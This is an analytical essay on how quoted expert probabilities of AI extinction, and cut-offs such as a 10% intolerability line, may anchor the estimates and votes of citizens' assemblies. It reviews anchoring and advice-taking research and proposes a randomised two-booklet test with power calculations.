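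The size of a shift in estimates is a poor guide to its effect on a vote. With an anchoring index of 0.36, as in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the median estimates of a group quoted 20% and a group quoted 5% would differ by 5.4 percentage points. For groups quoted 3% and 0.38%, the difference would be less than one point. The smaller shift could still change more votes if many members have estimates near 1%.

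Assemblies rarely face a single yes-or-no choice, though, and each measure has its own threshold. In this invented menu, costs are shares of the loss from extinction:

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold | Worth taking at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of AI laboratories | 0.005% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.38%, 3%, 5% and 20% |
| Slower development | 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 3%, 5% and 20% |
| A long halt | 5% | 50% | 10% | 20% only |

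The difference between 5% and 20% matters here because it determines whether the assembly recommends a halt. An assembly that only has to approve or reject audits could reach the same answer whichever of the four figures it heard.

The threshold depends on r as much as on anything else. If the slowdown removed 1% of the risk instead of 10%, its threshold would rise from 1% to 10%. Yet the figures that experts quote are nearly always for p. An exception is the study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks, because they gave each risk a probability of catastrophe both under business as usual and with "pragmatic" countermeasures. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average fell from 21.5% to 12%, and for competition between developers it fell from 16.6% to 7%. Dangerous capabilities look worse if one compares only the first numbers, but the countermeasures take about ten points off each. (The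 experts had no list of countermeasures in front of them, so they may have imagined quite different ones.)

People also disagree about L. Someone who counts only the eight billion people alive today will set a higher threshold than someone who counts all the generations that extinction would prevent. If the second person's L is a thousand times larger, the threshold for the slowdown falls from 1% to 0.001%, which is below nearly every published expert estimate.

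The model leaves out much that members may care about. It treats a 1% chance of losing everything as no worse than the certain loss of a hundredth of everything, which many people would dispute. Someone who favours precaution may want a measure even if nobody can estimate p. The model also leaves out who would be harmed and who is responsible. The 272 experts judged the public and the users of AI to be the most exposed, and held developers and governments most responsible. A member who agrees may support strict rules for developers for reasons of fairness, at almost any probability. A member who distrusts all the figures has no p to put into the formula, and might look instead for policies that would do good in any case, as Narayanan and Kapoor advise, in which case no quoted number would make much difference.

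### How much policy support follows belief

Nobody seems to have measured how a quoted extinction probability affects support for AI policy. The closest large body of evidence comes from experiments, mostly on climate change, in which researchers tell people what share of experts agree on a claim.

Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues recruited 10,527 people online for the widest test, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). About a third read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and another third read an unrelated control message. The table gives the difference between these two groups in standard deviations. The last column shows how many people in 100 who read the consensus message would be above the control group's median, assuming that answers follow bell curves. If the message had no effect, that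 number would be 50.

| Outcome | Effect | People in 100 above the control median |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 68 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52 |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51 |

People learned what scientists think, changed their own beliefs a little, and hardly changed their support for action, if at all. The evidence against any effect on support is weak, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.08. Even an effect of 0.08 would shift only about three people in a hundred, though that could decide the vote in an evenly split assembly.

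The threshold model may partly explain this pattern. A small rise in belief changes a person's support only if it carries them past the point where a policy seems worth its cost, and most people are probably not that close. Support for climate action also depends on what people think the policies would cost and whether they would work, and the message contained nothing about either.

The remaining participants read the same 97% message and were also told that 88% of climate scientists agree that climate change is a crisis. This addition did not increase worry, support for action or the belief that there is a crisis. People had already guessed 84% on average, so they learned little from the number. Većkalov and colleagues also suggest that 88% may not be high enough to convince anyone, because even slight dissent among scientists can weaken such a message.

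The number itself seems to affect what people think experts believe. Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, found that Americans gave higher estimates of the agreement among climate scientists after reading a statement with a number than after reading one without. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, some participants read that 97% of climate scientists agree and others read that 63% do, which is closer to an organiser's choice between two experts' figures.

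In an experiment published in 2026, about 1,600 Americans guessed what percentage of a group supports expanding nuclear energy, saw the actual percentage and guessed again. Some were asked about scientists, 65% of whom are in favour, and others about one of the two main political parties. Guesses rose by about nine points more among people who saw the scientists' figure than among the rest. But this did not improve their opinions of nuclear power, and the researchers' analysis suggests that the revised guesses were associated with slightly worse opinions of it. I would give this result little weight, because everyone saw some percentage and the questions were about whether nuclear energy is safe, clean or cheap rather than about any policy.

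These results don't carry over directly to extinction probabilities, because a share of experts is not a probability. If 97% of scientists say that humans are changing the climate, the listener should conclude that the claim is almost certainly true. If every expert on a panel puts the chance of extinction at 3%, they all agree that extinction probably won't happen. The two kinds of number are also easy to confuse. Some listeners who hear that 51% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction may conclude that the risk is 51%.

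Surveys about AI show the same gap between concern and demands for action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI, yet the public ranks AI well below problems such as war and unemployment. When the researchers tested messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the most effective. The paper argues for a campaign strategy, so its explanations deserve some caution. An assembly also removes one of the obstacles the paper describes, because members have come for the weekend to think about AI, whether or not they rank it above unemployment. Belief and recommendation could well be more closely connected there than in a five-minute online survey.

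### Where the 10% line came from

Some organisers may prefer to avoid this arithmetic and give members a fixed threshold above which a risk is unacceptable. One already in circulation comes from IDM, which told its readers that many risk-governance frameworks would deem a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". IDM was reporting on the study of 272 experts that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland ran in late 2025.

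MIT Sloan's announcement, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), describes the risks in a heading as "far above standard tolerability thresholds". Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group, says in it that the nuclear power and aviation industries would consider risks at that level intolerable. The announcement also cautions against combining the separate risks into one figure. Someone who ignored this and treated 18 risks of 10% each as independent would get a combined figure of 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%.

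The research report uses 10% in two ways. In the results, it is a convenient level for comparing 24 risks, and a note explains that it is not an objective threshold and that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across it. False information, at 12.8%, has a confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%, so it may already be below 10%. In the discussion, the report describes 10% over five years as a level that many frameworks would consider intolerable, and cites two documents about dams, one from the US Army Corps of Engineers and one from the Bureau of Reclamation.

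The Bureau of Reclamation issued the first interim version of its guidelines in 1997. The current version, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022), contains no 10% line. The case for spending money on a dam grows stronger as its yearly chance of failure rises above these levels:

- 1 in 10,000 if a failure would kill up to ten people
- 1 in 100,000 if it would kill a hundred
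- 1 in a million if it would kill a thousand or more.

The first level is low enough to add little to the dangers of ordinary life. An average American has about a 0.9% chance of dying in any given year, which is 90 times higher. Between ten and a thousand deaths, the permitted probability is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, just as C/(rL) is to L. It stops falling at 1 in a million because, below that, further spending on a dam brings too little benefit.

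A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, roughly 200 times the highest of these levels and 21,000 times the lowest. Such a risk would be intolerable for a dam, but someone who hears only that could easily conclude that the limit for dams is 10% over five years.

The Bureau of Reclamation makes no claim about what risk society should accept. It says that a risk estimate above its guideline level is not enough to justify action, because both the estimates and the guidelines are inexact. Even when a dam's estimated risk is below that level, engineers should still make improvements that are "reasonably practicable". American dam engineers took this principle from British regulation of hazardous industries, by way of Australia.

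The choice of threshold can decide the outcome by itself. Spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year and the experts' 3% to about 1 in 2,600. Both annual rates are far above the dam guideline for a thousand deaths or more, while both original percentages are below 10% if a reader overlooks the different periods. Which group the assembly believes matters only if the threshold falls between the two estimates, as the 1% in the slowdown example does.

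### How a cut-off can act as an anchor

Like Plous's questions about nuclear war, the statement "A risk of 10% would be intolerable" invites members to compare their own estimates with a given number. A member who would have said 1% may say 3%, and one who would have said 40% may say 30%. Canadian judges similarly awarded more after reading a reminder of the legal maximum, even though that number was only meant as a limit.

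The MIT and Queensland researchers saw a similar danger in their own questionnaire. They described the pragmatic countermeasures in a single sentence because a more specific description, such as a percentage of national income, might have anchored the experts. But between rounds they showed the experts how their colleagues had answered, as Delphi studies like this one normally do. Anchoring may therefore have affected the final percentages, along with what the experts learned from one another's reasons.

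Unlike an expert's estimate, a cut-off can move a member's threshold for action as well as their estimate of the risk. Suppose a member thinks the risk is 2% and would support a slowdown at anything above 1%. If reading about the 10% cut-off moves only the estimate, by 30% of its distance to 10%, the member now believes the risk is 4.4% and still supports the slowdown. If it moves only the threshold by the same proportion, the threshold rises to 3.7% and the member no longer supports the slowdown. If it moves both by that proportion, the estimate is still above the threshold and the vote stays the same. That holds for any starting values, because moving both numbers by the same proportion narrows the gap between them without reversing their order.

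No experiment appears to have tested which of the two moves more. It may be the threshold, since most people have never considered what chance of extinction they would accept, and a sentence about official frameworks sounds like an answer. IDM's article shows how this might happen by accident. Shortly after the sentence about 10%, it gives the tournament's figure of about 3% for human extinction this century, and a hurried reader could conclude that 3% is well within the limit. But a 10% chance of a million deaths, the smallest toll the 272 experts were to count as catastrophic, means 100,000 expected deaths, while a 3% chance of eight billion deaths means 240 million.

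## Ways to limit and measure the influence of quoted figures

An organiser who has to mention experts' figures, or a cut-off such as 10%, can try to reduce their influence on members' estimates. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from questions about things such as car prices and staff ratings, so applying it to extinction risk takes some judgement. Each remedy has a drawback, and several introduce their own influence on members.

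### Private estimates before any figure

The easiest remedy is to have members write down an estimate privately before they open the booklet. This gives them a view of their own to compare with the expert's, and gives the organiser the first estimate needed to calculate a weight of advice. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies comparing people who made an estimate before seeing advice with people who saw the advice first. Those who saw the advice first tended to push away from it, so fewer of them ended up close to it. Pushing away is a drawback when the advice is good. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, the people who judged first were more accurate, and bad advice influenced them less.

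The private estimate can itself become an anchor, though perhaps not in the strict sense. Schultze (2019) notes that decision-makers tend to give their own initial opinion too much weight, and Yaniv (2012) argues that holding a prior opinion biases how people weigh what others tell them. A member who writes down 40% after ten seconds' thought, then hears a careful case for 3%, would end at about 26% if they gave the advice the average weight of 0.39. Without the initial estimate, they might have settled much lower.

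Asking people for a range would probably help, because "somewhere between 0.1% and 30%" commits a person to less than "5%" does. Formal procedures for eliciting probabilities from experts take similar precautions. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, for example, has experts make their judgements privately before discussing them, and asks for the lowest and highest plausible values before a central one. An assembly could do both with a one-page form.

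Members who think first may also influence the expert speakers. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, argue that people who have thought hard about a decision are more likely to reveal their own view when they ask for advice. A member who has just written 30% may ask an expert, "I'd say about 30%, is that fair?", and the expert may give a higher figure than they otherwise would have. If the member asks three experts the same question, all three answers may lean towards 30%. In *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), people who put a number in their question gained less from averaging several advisers' answers, because the answers then shared a source of error. Moderators can ask members to leave numbers out of their questions.

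### Reasons why the figure might be wrong

Having people argue against a number has a better record than most remedies. Mussweiler and Strack (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, describe an experiment with 60 car mechanics and dealers. A man arrived at each workplace with a ten-year-old Opel, said he thought it should sell for about 2,800 German marks (or, to other experts, 5,000), and asked whether that was too high or too low. He told half of the experts that a friend had called the price too low (or too high), and asked what argued against it. Then he asked for their own valuation. These are the averages in marks:

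| | Heard 5,000 | Heard 2,800 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no reasons | 3,563 | 2,520 | 1,043 |
| Gave reasons against the price | 3,130 | 2,783 | 347 |

Giving reasons cut the gap by two thirds. Each cell had only 15 experts, so the true reduction could be much smaller or larger. The friend's opinion was also advice, and some experts may have followed it without being influenced by their own reasons.

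*Designing to Debias*, by Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, was a larger test and found a smaller benefit. It asked 1,221 British public employees to set a deadline for answering citizens' emails and to rate a colleague's performance. Some had to state two reasons why the number they had seen (the anchor) was too high or too low. This narrowed the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups from 20.0 to 13.8 days on the first task and from 18.6 to 9.8 points on the second, reductions of 31% and 47%. The researchers asked for only two reasons because people who struggle to find more may decide that the number was right. In an earlier study of hindsight bias, asking for two reasons had helped, but asking for ten had not.

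*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* also found less anchoring when experimenters tried to counteract it, so some remedies almost certainly work. How this one works is less clear. Mussweiler and Strack designed it to correct selective recall, which fits the metastudy's results less well than adjustment does. Their second experiment suggests a simpler explanation. Thirty-one students estimated the chance that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and the chance that Oskar Lafontaine would be nominated to stand in it. They first compared each chance with 20% or 80%, which they believed to be random numbers, and then listed three arguments for the outcome, three against it, or none.

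Students who argued for the outcome gave estimates about one standard deviation higher than students who argued against it. The difference between those who had seen 80% and those who had seen 20% did not depend significantly on the arguments. Arguing apparently shifts the estimate in the direction of the arguments without removing the anchor's effect, so it cancels the anchor only if the two effects are opposite and about equal. Students who saw 80% and argued against the outcome ended lower than those who saw 20% and argued for it, but with about ten people in each group, this could be chance.

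If an assembly's moderator asks members for two reasons why an expert's 20% is too high, their estimates will probably fall, whether the 20% misled them or taught them something. Mussweiler and Strack themselves warn that the method can make an accurate judgment worse by correcting for an influence that was never there. A fair version would ask for one reason why the figure may be too high and one why it may be too low. But Nagtegaal and colleagues chose to specify a direction because earlier research had found this more effective than asking for reasons in general, so the fair version may be less effective. It would at least get members to discuss what the figure is based on.

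### Warnings

An organiser might warn members that numbers tend to pull estimates towards them. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) tried seven versions of such a warning in a study of 408 students, who estimated how many doctors the local telephone directory listed. All but a control group had copied down an ID number and compared it with the number of doctors. Some got the warning before they saw the ID number, some after it, and some only after they had given an estimate, which they could then change.

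Every group that had seen the ID number, with or without a warning, gave higher estimates than the control group, and no warned group differed significantly from the unwarned group that saw the number. Students who were warned after their first estimates, which averaged 745, lowered them, but the new estimates were still far above the control group's.

The content of the warning had some influence, but not a helpful one. When the experimenters wrongly said that large numbers make people guess too low, the average guess was 641. When they correctly said, before the comparison, that large numbers make people guess too high, the averages were between 487 and 539. People seem to have adjusted their guesses in whichever direction the warning implied.

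Nobody knows whether an estimate of extinction risk should be adjusted up or down from a quoted figure. Simmons (2010) found that people try to adjust away from a number they have been given, but are often unsure which way to go. A member who has heard 10% and a general warning about the figure's influence has the same problem. A more specific warning ("this figure has probably made your estimate too high") would solve it only by telling the member what to think about the risk.

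Later tests also give little reason to expect that warnings reduce anchoring. In a 2005 study of 48 people at a railway station, Epley and Gilovich reported that a warning helped with numbers people thought of themselves but not with numbers someone else supplied. Smith and Norris (2019), in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, repeated the study three times with 599 people in total and found no overall effect on either kind of number. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2022), in *Replicating Epley and Gilovich*, ran three more replications with 653 people and found no evidence that warnings reduced anchoring.

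Warnings can also do harm. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, reviewed research on people who knew someone was about to try to persuade them. Some resist, to protect their views or avoid looking gullible, while others move to a moderate position to seem open-minded. After a warning about numbers, a member who resists may ignore a well-informed speaker, and one who moves to the middle may say 50%, which is a high estimate of extinction risk.

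### Different orders, two formats or no figures

If the order of the figures matters, an organiser can vary it between small groups. With five experts, five of the 120 possible orders are enough to put each expert once in every position. The organiser can produce them by repeatedly moving the first name on a list to the end, and ten small groups could then use each order twice. Each expert would nearly always follow the same colleague, so if that matters it is better to draw the orders by lot. Varying the order stops an order effect from pushing the whole assembly the same way, though it doesn't protect any single member from the effect. It also lets members who heard different orders compare notes. The method is easy with printed sheets but nearly impossible with speakers on a stage, and it does nothing about which experts the organiser chose to quote.

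Printing each probability in two formats deals with a different problem. A figure of 0.4% is the same as 1 in 250, and 20% is the same as 1 in 5, but a person drawn towards the printed number may end up in different places. Suppose that a member who starts at 5%, or 1 in 20, goes halfway to each expert's number:

| Expert's figure | Halfway in percentages | Halfway in "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4%, or 1 in 250 | 2.7% | 1 in 135, or 0.7% |
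| 20%, or 1 in 5 | 12.5% | 1 in 12.5, or 8% |

In this example, "1 in X" favours the reassuring expert both times. An organiser who prints only one format could therefore help one side, which printing both at least avoids. Members can also answer in both formats. Some will probably give contradictory answers, since the "1 in X" question with examples once produced far lower public estimates than the percentage question. A moderator can then ask them which answer is closer to what they mean. Using both formats clutters the page, though, and doubles the number of figures that could influence members. It is uncertain how much a second format reduces a figure's influence.

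Organisers could also leave the figures out. Members can't be drawn towards a number they haven't seen, but they will still arrive with numbers from the news and can look up others during breaks. The organiser then has no control over which figures circulate or whether anyone explains what they cover. Leaving figures out also influences the assembly. The audience at the Harvard event started with an average estimate of about 50%, and withholding the survey median of 5% from a similar group would leave them more alarmed than most AI researchers. Members who started at 0.1% would not learn that the survey median is much higher than their own estimate.

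An expert's probability is also relevant testimony, and members who never hear it can't ask what it is based on. In the studies by Rader and colleagues, both sequences led to better decisions than no advice. That favours disclosure, though less strongly than it seems, because those questions had answers against which the advice could be checked. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the figures carry no authority has less reason to include them, but would still have to explain to the members why the experts' words were cut.

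### What an evaluator should record

Organisations that commission assemblies need to measure the influence of quoted figures so that they can answer critics of the outcome. OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* warn that groups opposed to the recommendations will scrutinise how members reached them, and point out that an evaluation can show whether the criticism is justified. An AI company that disliked a call for a slowdown could say that a single frightening percentage had produced it, and campaigners could blame a tiny percentage if the assembly recommended nothing.

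The OECD wants evaluators to be as independent as the scale of the process allows, and to use surveys, interviews, observation and a review of the materials. For an assembly on AI, that review could list every probability members read or heard, with its source, the outcome and period it referred to, and when it came up. The list should include figures from question sessions, since no booklet will contain them.

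Reports by members and organisers themselves would be a poor way to detect anchoring, although the OECD says they can also contribute to learning for smaller and shorter processes. In the experiment with the telephone directory, Wilson and colleagues asked students how much the ID number had affected them. Those who said it had no effect still estimated an average of 365 doctors, compared with 219 in the control group. They also thought the number had influenced other people more than themselves. The evaluator therefore has to compare people who saw different figures.

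### A test with two booklets

An assembly could make that comparison on itself, by giving different small groups different briefings. It could work like this:

1. Some weeks before the event, members answer a survey that asks for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, excluding disempowerment.
2. The organiser assigns each small group by lot to one of two booklets, identical except that one quotes an expert who says 0.4% and the other an expert who says 15%.
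3. Members read the booklet and answer the question again, privately, before anyone talks.
4. After discussion in their small groups, they answer once more and cast a provisional secret vote on the proposals.
5. Everyone receives both booklets and an explanation of the experiment. The assembly then meets as a whole, and members give a final estimate and cast the votes that count.

The answers at step 3 show the effect of the figures alone, and those at step 4 show whether discussion has reduced or increased it. Comparing the two sets of small groups after step 5 shows whether full disclosure removes the difference between their estimates. If the difference persists, early figures have an effect that later information does not undo, which would be important to anyone planning a briefing.

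The survey in step 1 comes early so that members will have partly forgotten their answers by the time they read the booklet. Writing an estimate just before reading could weaken the effect the experiment is meant to measure. To separate anchoring from learning, an assembly would need another booklet with a figure that members are told is random.

Members should report their confidence separately from their estimate. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader, 2022) distinguishes a change in someone's best guess from a change in how they spread probability over the other possible answers, and warns that advice can make people overconfident. Two members may both say 5% after reading the booklet, but one would be amazed to learn that the best-informed estimate was 10%, while the other could easily believe 40%. A survey that asked only for the best guess would miss this difference,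 which matters because the second member has more reason to support precautions and further research.

The votes matter most because the recommendations depend on them. The ballot should list several policies of differing severity, since a shift in estimates may change support for a long halt without changing support for audits.

Some people will object that an assembly is not the place for an experiment and that its members deserve the same information. The OECD's *Unleashing the Policy Potential of Rigorous Impact Evaluation and Randomised Trials* (2025) argues that careful design and involving those affected can meet concerns about randomised trials of public policy. Here, the organiser could tell members at the start that booklets differ between groups and that everyone will see all of them before the final vote. Both figures must be genuine and come with the same detail about who gave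 them. The objection keeps some force, because a member who formed a view at step 3 may still carry it into the final vote. But in an ordinary assembly, every member sees the same selection of figures and nobody learns how it affected them.

### Why one assembly of 100 is not enough

The experiment is easy to run but hard to run on a useful scale. Suppose each version of the booklet goes to n people, and measure the difference between the two average estimates in standard deviations. Chance alone makes that difference vary with a standard error of √(2/n). At the usual 5% significance level, an observed difference counts as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing that mark, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The smallest difference that the experiment can reliably detect is therefore about

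(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n) = 2.8 × √(2/n).

With 100 members split into two arms of 50, this is 2.8 × 0.2 = 0.56 standard deviations. With 500 in each arm, it is 0.18.

The formula assumes that people answer independently, which stops being true once they have talked. The *intra-group correlation* is the share of the variation in answers that lies between small groups rather than within them. If it is 0.1 and the groups have ten members each, the variance of an average grows by a factor of

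1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9,

and the detectable difference grows by √1.9 ≈ 1.38. For an assembly of 100, it goes from 0.56 to about 0.77. In effect, the 50 people in each arm provide as much information as 26 who had never met. Even 0.77 is a little optimistic, because each arm contains only five small groups, and allowing for that gives about 0.88.

The last two columns below convert these differences into percentage points, for answers with a standard deviation of 25 points.

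| People per arm | Before discussion | After discussion | Before, in points | After, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 14 | 19 |
| 240 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 6 | 9 |
| 500 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 4 | 6 |

An assembly of 100 would clearly show an effect of 0.825, the average in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, before discussion and perhaps afterwards. But that average comes mainly from experiments where people compared the number with the answer and gave their estimate moments later. If the wheel-of-fortune index of 0.36 applied, booklets quoting 0.4% and 15% would produce a gap of about 5 percentage points, or 0.2 standard deviations, between the two groups' estimates. An assembly of 100 would have only about a 17% chance of detecting a gap of that size, even before discussion, so a non-significant result would be very weak evidence that the figures had no influence. If the assembly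 did detect the gap, it would overstate its size by a factor of about two or more, because only an observed gap of at least 0.39 standard deviations can reach significance.

Effects on votes are even harder to detect. When support for a proposal is near 50%, a study with 50 people in each arm can reliably detect a difference of 28 percentage points, for example 36% in one arm and 64% in the other. Detecting a difference of ten points, which is easily enough to reverse a decision, would take about 390 people in each arm if they voted independently.

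Adjusting for members' estimates in the early survey lowers the smallest detectable difference before discussion from 0.56 to 0.40, if those estimates have a correlation of 0.7 with later ones. Adding a third booklet without figures would undo most of this gain, because each arm would have 33 people and the smallest detectable difference without the adjustment would be 0.69.

The required sample size is also a reason why the two booklets should differ in their choice of figures rather than the order. In the Prague experiment on animals' weights, reversing the order of two anchors changed estimates by about 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small would take almost 1,600 people in each arm.

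Researchers can get a large enough sample by repeating the same experiment in several assemblies and combining the results, with the questions, booklets and method of analysis fixed in advance. They would need about 390 people in each arm, or eight assemblies of 100, to detect a gap of 0.2 standard deviations before discussion, and about fifteen assemblies to detect the same gap after discussion.
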